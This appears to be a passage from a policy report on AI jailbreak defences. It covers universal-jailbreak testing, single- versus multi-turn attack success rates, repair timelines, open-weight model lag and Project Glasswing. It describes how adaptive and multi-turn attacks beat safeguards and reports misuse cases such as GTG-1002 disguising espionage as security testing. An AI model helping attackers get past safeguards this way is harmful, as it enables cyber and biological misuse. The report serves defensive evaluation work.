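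An automated grader classified each attack as a success or a failure. In a check against human judgement, it wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. In biology, it missed a third of real successes. If that rate held for every attack, an attack that worked on all 72 biological requests would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold.

Its errors are unlikely to be spread so evenly, and the same test found ten universal biological jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the finding that no model had such a jailbreak in July is weaker than it looks. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some jailbreaks, but see no sign that this changed the ranking.

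### How GPT-5.6 Sol could pass and still fall to experts

FAR.AI's attacks were fixed in advance. Some sent a follow-up message, but none changed in response to what the model had said. Attacks that adapt to their target can be especially effective against well-defended models, but the researchers left them out because they cost much more to run. A specialist at UK AISI spends most of a search adapting attacks, and may invent a technique that isn't in any public collection.

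The two organisations also tested different uses of the model. FAR.AI sent requests through an ordinary chat interface, while the institute's jailbreaks kept working during long agentic tasks, which give a model more opportunities to go wrong. The institute attacked GPT-5.6 before its release, and OpenAI then worked on the weaknesses the institute reported. FAR.AI tested Sol in the week of 13 July, a few days after launch, so it may have faced stronger safeguards.

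GPT-5.5 had a similar record. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on it around the end of June, about two months after the institute had jailbroken it in six hours. A good result on the leaderboard therefore means a developer has dealt with well-known attacks. A bad result is much more informative, because other companies already use defences that stop those attacks.

A unit could run an automated set of tests like FAR.AI's after every change to the safeguards and delay the release if any universal jailbreak appeared. It could use the slower expert searches to measure how well the safeguards resist skilled attackers.

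### What Gray Swan's scores leave out

Gray Swan had tested 54 models for chemical and biological misuse by December 2026. Its main score is the chance that one attempt succeeds. The last column below, which isn't part of Gray Swan's results, shows what the biological score would mean for an attacker who made 50 independent attempts.

| Model, tested in November 2026 | Chemical, one attempt | Biological, one attempt | Biological, at least one success in 50 |
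|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 77% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 96% |

Real attempts aren't independent. Someone who repeats an attack that the model reliably blocks will keep failing, so the last column may be too high. An attacker who learns from each refusal may succeed more often than the column shows. Either way, a model that blocks 97% of single attempts doesn't stop 97% of attackers. A success here means getting one forbidden answer, which is much less than finding a universal jailbreak.

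iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* says that Gray Swan found safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakening under sustained pressure, but gives no figures. Tests by Cisco on 15 slightly older models suggest how large the effect can be. Attacks in a single message worked 2.19% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% on GPT-5.4. When the attacker could continue the conversation, the rates rose to 11.16% and 24.68%.

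The two models look almost equally safe when tested with single messages, but GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often in conversations. Gemini 3 Pro and one version of Grok 4.1 Fast each did worse in conversations by more than 54 percentage points, while three Amazon models did better. The tests have to include both measures because no fixed multiplier converts one score into the other.

Gray Swan already reports its prompt injection tests differently, as the chance that an AI agent falls for at least one of 15 attacks. That chance ranged from 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. With a similar score for jailbreaks, perhaps after one, ten and 100 attempts, a unit could better judge the threat from a persistent attacker and how much time monitoring has to catch one.

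Gray Swan earns money from companies whose models it scores. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among Gray Swan's clients. Its co-founder Zico Kolter also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan says that it pays for its public tests itself and controls what it publishes. It doesn't seem to favour its partners, since it developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, yet an Nvidia model was the easiest to break in its November contest, with 11.4% of attempts on it succeeding. An outside check of the scores would still be useful, particularly because OpenAI's models do well.

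Any of these scores can also go out of date quickly. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that models' scores on its biological test changed from one day to the next, and took this as a sign that developers were altering their safeguards. A published score should therefore include the exact test date as well as the model's name.

### What deserves the credit

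The best-protected models have become harder to jailbreak, but several things changed at once. Developers built better models, trained them differently, widened their safety margins and hired more people to work on safeguards.

Greater general ability explains little of the improvement in safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition. Ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. A more capable model can be easier to attack, for example if it can decode a message that a simpler classifier can't. Davies concludes that safeguards improve because companies invest in engineering.

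Some of that investment goes into training models to refuse misuse themselves, as well as into classifiers and monitoring. LatchBio, which tests AI on biological work, found that Grok 4.6 refused dangerous requests through its own trained behaviour, whereas most other models relied on separate moderation. LatchBio saw no mistaken refusals. xAI says Grok 4.6 was the only system to score above 50% both at refusing disguised hazardous tasks and at completing routine ones. This is an advance over models that fall short on either measure, but a model could score above 50% on both and still help with almost half the hazardous tasks.

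A model's settings can affect how often attacks succeed as much as its safeguards do. Cisco found that the success rate of attacks over several messages on Grok 4.1 Fast was about 45 percentage points lower when reasoning was turned on, so that the model worked through a problem before answering. A safeguards team that compared this year's reasoning model with last year's model without reasoning might credit its own work for an improvement that came from someone else's change.

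Wider safety margins probably explain part of Fable 5's result. FAR.AI scored the models only on harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would have passed. It tested Fable 5 in July, when Anthropic was still blocking almost all biology questions. But wide margins can't be the whole explanation, because FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak in any subject in Claude Opus 4.8, the model that answers when Fable 5's coding classifier blocks a request.

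The best evidence for standing units is that the strongest safeguards came after long, continuous work. Timm and colleagues attribute these safeguards to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement, beginning with the layered defences that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. The institute reports that differences between companies usually reflect how much effort they put in and which models they choose to protect most.

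These are observations about a few companies that also differ in money, staff and customers. Piet and colleagues' experiment with 2023 data comes closer to isolating the effect of continuous repair. In that experiment, retraining a classifier every week prevented most of its misses. But a scheduled program did most of the retraining, so the result is stronger evidence for regular retraining than for permanent staff.

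Improvements can also be narrow. FAR.AI's expert attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, while the number in each of the other four subjects stayed about the same or rose. This looks like the result of targeted work on biology. The same unit could therefore seem well ahead of attackers if judged only by its biological results, and behind them if judged by its cyber results.

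A developer could run a fairer experiment on its own product by putting two sets of safeguards around the same model, one frozen three months ago and one that the unit has updated since. It would assign each tester to one version at random, without telling them which. Suppose that 20 searches of the old version averaged six hours and 20 searches of the new one averaged twelve. If search times varied as in the earlier example, chance would produce such a large improvement less than 3% of the time. The experiment would take 360 hours of expert work, which a large company could easily afford.

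The developer would also have to measure false positives on both versions, because the unit could otherwise score well by blocking more of everything. A good result would show only that the unit's updates had helped. The developer would still have to judge whether a temporary team could have produced them for less money.

### Comparing jailbreak repair with software patching

Security managers usually ask how soon attackers exploited a software flaw and how soon users had a patch. A jailbreak unit can ask the same questions about a jailbreak, but it can't use the target times set for software.

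In ordinary software security, "time to exploit" often means the time between a flaw's publication and the first known attack. Publication gives everyone the same start date, and also helps attackers who didn't know about the flaw. A jailbreak may have no publication date, so the developer has to estimate a start date from old traffic, if it has kept any.

Time to patch is hard to compare between jailbreak units and software companies, because a software company may finish a patch within days while its customers take months to install it. Users of a hosted model have nothing to install, so long delays in software don't show that jailbreak units must be equally slow.

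Counting repairs is less informative for jailbreaks than for software bugs. Mozilla's 423 security fixes in Firefox in April 2026 each dealt with a bug in identifiable code, but a safeguards team could report 423 repairs after blocking 423 wordings of one technique. It would be more useful to report how many techniques the team had blocked, and how many of them worked again when testers reworded them 30 and 90 days later.

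For each jailbreak, the unit should record the dates of the earliest known use, the first report, the first temporary block, the full repair and the latest successful retest. It can then publish the median time between these dates, along with the times for the slowest tenth of cases, since the median can be low even when one serious jailbreak stayed open for months. Unresolved cases have to be included too. If a unit repairs nine jailbreaks in two days each and leaves another open for 100 days, its median for completed repairs is still two days.

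### Misuse that got through

This work is meant to prevent harm, but cases of real misuse are hard to use as a measure of success. Suppose 100 groups misuse a model in one year and the unit catches 20 of them. The next year, its safeguards deter a quarter of the groups and its monitoring catches 40% of the rest. The unit will report 30 cases, up from 20, although the number of groups misusing the model has fallen from 100 to 75.

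The number of published cases is an unreliable measure of misuse, partly because a developer with weak monitoring will find few. Published cases prove that some misuse gets through but can't show whether the total is rising or falling.

The clearest account of a group getting past safeguards is still Anthropic's report on GTG-1002, whose operators presented their espionage as security testing. Timm and colleagues write that individuals have also used AI models to plan mass shootings and bombings. One of the two sources they cite for this is a news report of a lawsuit in Florida against OpenAI, so at least part of the claim is an allegation not yet tested in court.

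They also cite a 2026 report by Antonia Juelich, published by the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, on how the terrorist group Boko Haram uses leading AI models. In their summary, terrorist groups have used AI to help with combat and everyday operations. This is important evidence that violent organisations find the models useful, even without a specialist weapons programme. It is weaker evidence of how well safeguards work, because a group can get a lot of everyday help, such as translation or planning a journey, without any jailbreak. If its members had to learn jailbreaks to get help with fighting, the safeguards at least made that help harder to get.

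A count of jailbreaks would miss accurate answers to plain questions about dangerous subjects. The Next Web reports that hundreds of people asked ChatGPT about poisons after an upgrade to the model, and that biology experts judged some of the answers "dangerously accurate". Safeguards may have failed there without an elaborate attack, though many of those people may have been curious, or worried about something they had swallowed, and the report doesn't establish that anyone was harmed. The UK institute has also found models that answered some malicious requests directly.

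For every case of misuse, a unit should record whether the person needed a jailbreak, which one, and whether the developer already knew about it. If the developer had known about the jailbreak for a month without fixing it, the unit needs more staff or better priorities. If nobody had seen the technique before, the unit needs better testing or monitoring. If the model answered a plain request, the developer has to change the model's rules or training, and fixing known jailbreaks faster would not have prevented the harm.

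## Misuse that a standing unit cannot stop by patching

Some of the misuse a unit hears about will involve models it cannot change. A patch works only if whoever runs the model installs it, and someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can skip the patch and often undo the model's refusal training too.

### Models that nobody can recall

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, explains that a developer who releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor or ban users, improve the safeguards on existing copies, or withdraw the model. In the institute's own tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a cyber task, but this only meant the testers needed a few extra attempts. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the safeguards on Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight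 model, didn't block exploit development at all.

Criminals already use such models. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes a free tool that automates hacking with whichever language model the user connects to it. The attackers' installations that investigators examined most often used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, which is cheap and showed no guardrails against this use. A hosted service could still close an attacker's account, but it could not stop an attacker who runs a private copy of DeepSeek.

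ARTEX also shows that withdrawing software achieves little once copies exist. Its developer took it down on 8 October after reports of abuse, but in early November researchers found more than 1,600 installations exposed to the internet. Model weights can spread in the same way.

### How long a repair withholds a capability

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its general index of ability.

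UK AISI estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* similarly gives 5.7 months, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives six to seven for the newer GLM-5.3.

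These figures describe past lags and may predict the next one poorly. UK AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. CAISI found GLM-5.2 still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Epoch's estimate of four months may also be too low. *How far behind are open models* suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show, which would make it nearly eight months.

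Suppose that an open-weight model matches a closed one after *L* months, and that the unit repairs a jailbreak *t* months after the closed model first appeared. The repair then keeps the capability from attackers for at most *L* − *t* months:

| When the unit makes the repair | Time withheld if the lag is 4 months | If the lag is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| After 2 weeks | 3.5 months | 6.5 months |
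| After 2 months | 2 months | 5 months |
| After 4 months | None | 3 months |
| After 6 months | None | 1 month |

If repairs are spread evenly over the lag, they withhold the capability for an average of two to three and a half months. A jailbreak that stays open for 15 days covers an eighth of a four-month lag.

The lag starts when the capability first appears, which may be well before the public can use it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and released Fable 5 to the public two months later. When Fable 5 came back with its new classifier on 1 July, one to four months of a four-to-seven-month lag would have remained.

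Even these figures are upper limits because, as *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out, a refused attacker may get the same help sooner from a badly protected closed model. Cost is no obstacle to switching, since UK AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### The case for spending elsewhere

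If a patch delays misuse by only a few months, some of the money might do more good elsewhere. CNAS suggests allowing access only to people with verified identities, and helping likely targets of cyberattacks improve their security. Governments can also control dangerous materials and prepare the public for attacks that succeed.

The models that verified access reserves for approved professionals may not be much more capable than those anyone can download. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* describes tests by the evaluation company Vals on two simulated corporate networks. A restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81% of the objectives, and a DeepSeek model with public weights 73%. The difference was larger in the harder scenario, where OpenAI's model reached 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's reached 21. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with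 DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

Hardening means repairing and protecting the systems that attackers are likely to target. It works whichever model an attacker uses, or if they use none, but a very large number of people have to do the work. Che's *Why the Cyberpocalypse Might Hit China Harder* describes a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. A security firm found it in August 2026 with an OpenAI model, but the fix wasn't ready until late October. Break-in attempts began before the developers could announce it. A week after the announcement, American operators had patched just over a quarter of their exposed services, and Chinese operators had patched 4%.

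Controls on materials matter most for biological, chemical and explosive weapons, because someone who gets accurate instructions from a model still has to obtain the ingredients. Many companies that make DNA to order check the sequence and the customer, and governments restrict the sale of some explosive and toxic chemicals. These checks can stop someone whether they learned the method from an open-weight model or through a jailbreak. They fail when a supplier doesn't check or when the ingredients are household products. They also don't help against most computer crime, which needs no controlled materials.

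Public preparedness includes disease surveillance, stocks of vaccines and protective equipment, and hospitals that can keep treating patients when their computers fail. It limits the harm from an attack but doesn't prevent one. Because it also helps in natural epidemics and ordinary power cuts, the money is well spent even if AI misuse turns out to be rare.

### What delay is worth

Those who favour patching reply that the most dangerous capabilities appear first on closed models, so even a few months matter. UK AISI calls this period "preparation time" for defenders. Its value depends on how much defenders get done in that time. If they fix 10% of the remaining vulnerable systems every month, a four-month delay lets them fix 34% of the total before attackers get the capability, and a seven-month delay lets them fix 52%. If they fix only 2% a month, the same delays let them fix 8% and 13%.

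Delay and hardening therefore make each other more valuable. A government will get little from even an excellent safeguards team unless it also pays for faster patching or help for small organisations.

Fixes also have to reach users quickly once they are public. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

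Some people doubt that the delay prevents much harm. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls arguing that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had come out as an open-weight model in April. He thought GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, and more than a month after its release there was little sign of unusual damage. After a wave of critical software flaws in October, he largely stood by this argument, but nervously. He now expects that companies will have to make expensive changes to how they maintain software.

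Lambert's argument depends on whether GLM-5.3 matches Mythos. The two performed similarly in Anthropic's exploit tests, but Barry's estimate seems to place GLM-5.3 with closed models from before Mythos. If Barry is right, a quiet month after GLM-5.3's release is weak evidence of what an open-weight Mythos would have done. Lambert's point that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack is stronger.

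Open-weight models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week while a hospital can't. That is a good reason to give hospitals a head start, though it won't help those that can't afford to use it.

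Monitoring is another reason to keep funding the units. Anthropic could warn GTG-1002's targets because the group used a model on Anthropic's own machines. When attackers run a private copy of a model, nobody else receives logs of what they do. Investigators can still learn of misuse in other ways, as they did with ARTEX, which they discovered through the attackers' servers and victims. But the FBI didn't publish its alert until November, and attackers had been using the tool since at least August. By then, they had taken the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions in one campaign.

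Very strict blocking could make monitoring less useful by driving attackers to models that nobody watches. For a low-severity jailbreak, a unit may learn more by spending a few days watching the people who use it than by closing it immediately. The unit shouldn't leave a jailbreak open when a single answer could do serious harm.

### Comparing the options

| Measure | What it can stop | Who pays | How quickly it works |
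|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing closed models | Misuse of those models, until attackers can get the same help elsewhere | Developers, and customers whose harmless requests they block | Hours to weeks |
| Verified access | Anonymous use of a closed model's most dangerous functions | Developers and the users they check | Weeks to months |
| Hardening | Attacks on the repaired systems, whatever tools the attacker has | Software makers, volunteers and the systems' owners | Days for an urgent patch, years for old equipment |
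| Controls on materials | Attacks that need ingredients a supplier can refuse to sell | Suppliers, their customers and governments | Months if checks already exist, years if they need new laws |
| Public preparedness | No attacks, but it reduces the harm from them | Mostly taxpayers | Usually years |

Different people pay for these measures, so cutting one budget doesn't automatically fund another. An AI company that dismisses ten classifier engineers is unlikely to spend their salaries on hospital equipment. Its realistic choice is between more work on its own safeguards and, for example, paying people to repair widely used software. A government can more easily move money between a testing institute, the health service and grants for computer security.

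For computer crime, the next dollar should probably go to hardening systems that have unfixed flaws. For biological weapons, more of the money should go to controls on materials, because nobody can patch people's bodies the way they patch software. UK AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones covers only cyber tasks, so it can't show how soon they will catch up in biology.

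### Project Glasswing

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, it delayed the public release of Mythos Preview and gave selected defenders access so they could harden their software. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) names Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after a month about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. The company said nobody yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release.

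In June, Project Glasswing added about 150 organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have similar models within six to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would need the most advanced tools, so the project's 200 or so partners were only a beginning.

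The best evidence that the head start helped comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), which compares large American firms in the programme with Chinese and Russian firms that had no access. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Mediafax's article gives a smaller gain of about 40% compared with 26 large firms outside China. That comparison is probably fairer, because those firms are more like the ones with access.

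Mosk also found that the share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, while the number they exploited didn't change. Much of that fall comes from the rise in disclosures, since a 120% rise with the same number exploited cuts the share by 55%. The result suggests that attackers didn't take advantage of the extra disclosures, but it doesn't show that they attacked less.

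The programme has worked less well for open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that by 2 November Anthropic had counted 37,966 possible flaws and listed only 217 as fixed. Most had never reached a maintainer, so it is fairer to compare the 217 fixes with the roughly 5,100 flaws reported, which gives a rate of about 4%. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the public list leaves out flaws that partners quietly fixed in their own products.

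Volunteers still do much of the work. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program cURL, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 of them by early November. Nineteen weren't vulnerabilities, and six were of low severity. Anthropic said in May that some maintainers were asking it to slow down. Paying people to check reports and write patches would therefore probably do more for open-source software than finding more flaws.

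A standing unit can help such a programme from the start. While only partners have the model, the unit can watch their accounts for signs of stolen logins, which would give an attacker the model without most of its safeguards. It can also collect the jailbreaks partners find and fix the weaknesses they exploit before the public release. Afterwards, it can keep its strictest blocks on attacks against software that still lacks a patch, and tell maintainers which programs suspicious users are asking about.

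The lag also gives everyone dates to plan around. Four months after Mythos Preview's launch was 7 August, and seven months after was 7 November. Partners could have ranked their flaws in April and aimed to fix the most dangerous ones by 7 August. Once an open-weight model can do the same task, jailbreaks that unlock that task will get lower grades. The unit can then loosen its block on the task, which defenders also need to do, and move its staff to capabilities that attackers still can't download.
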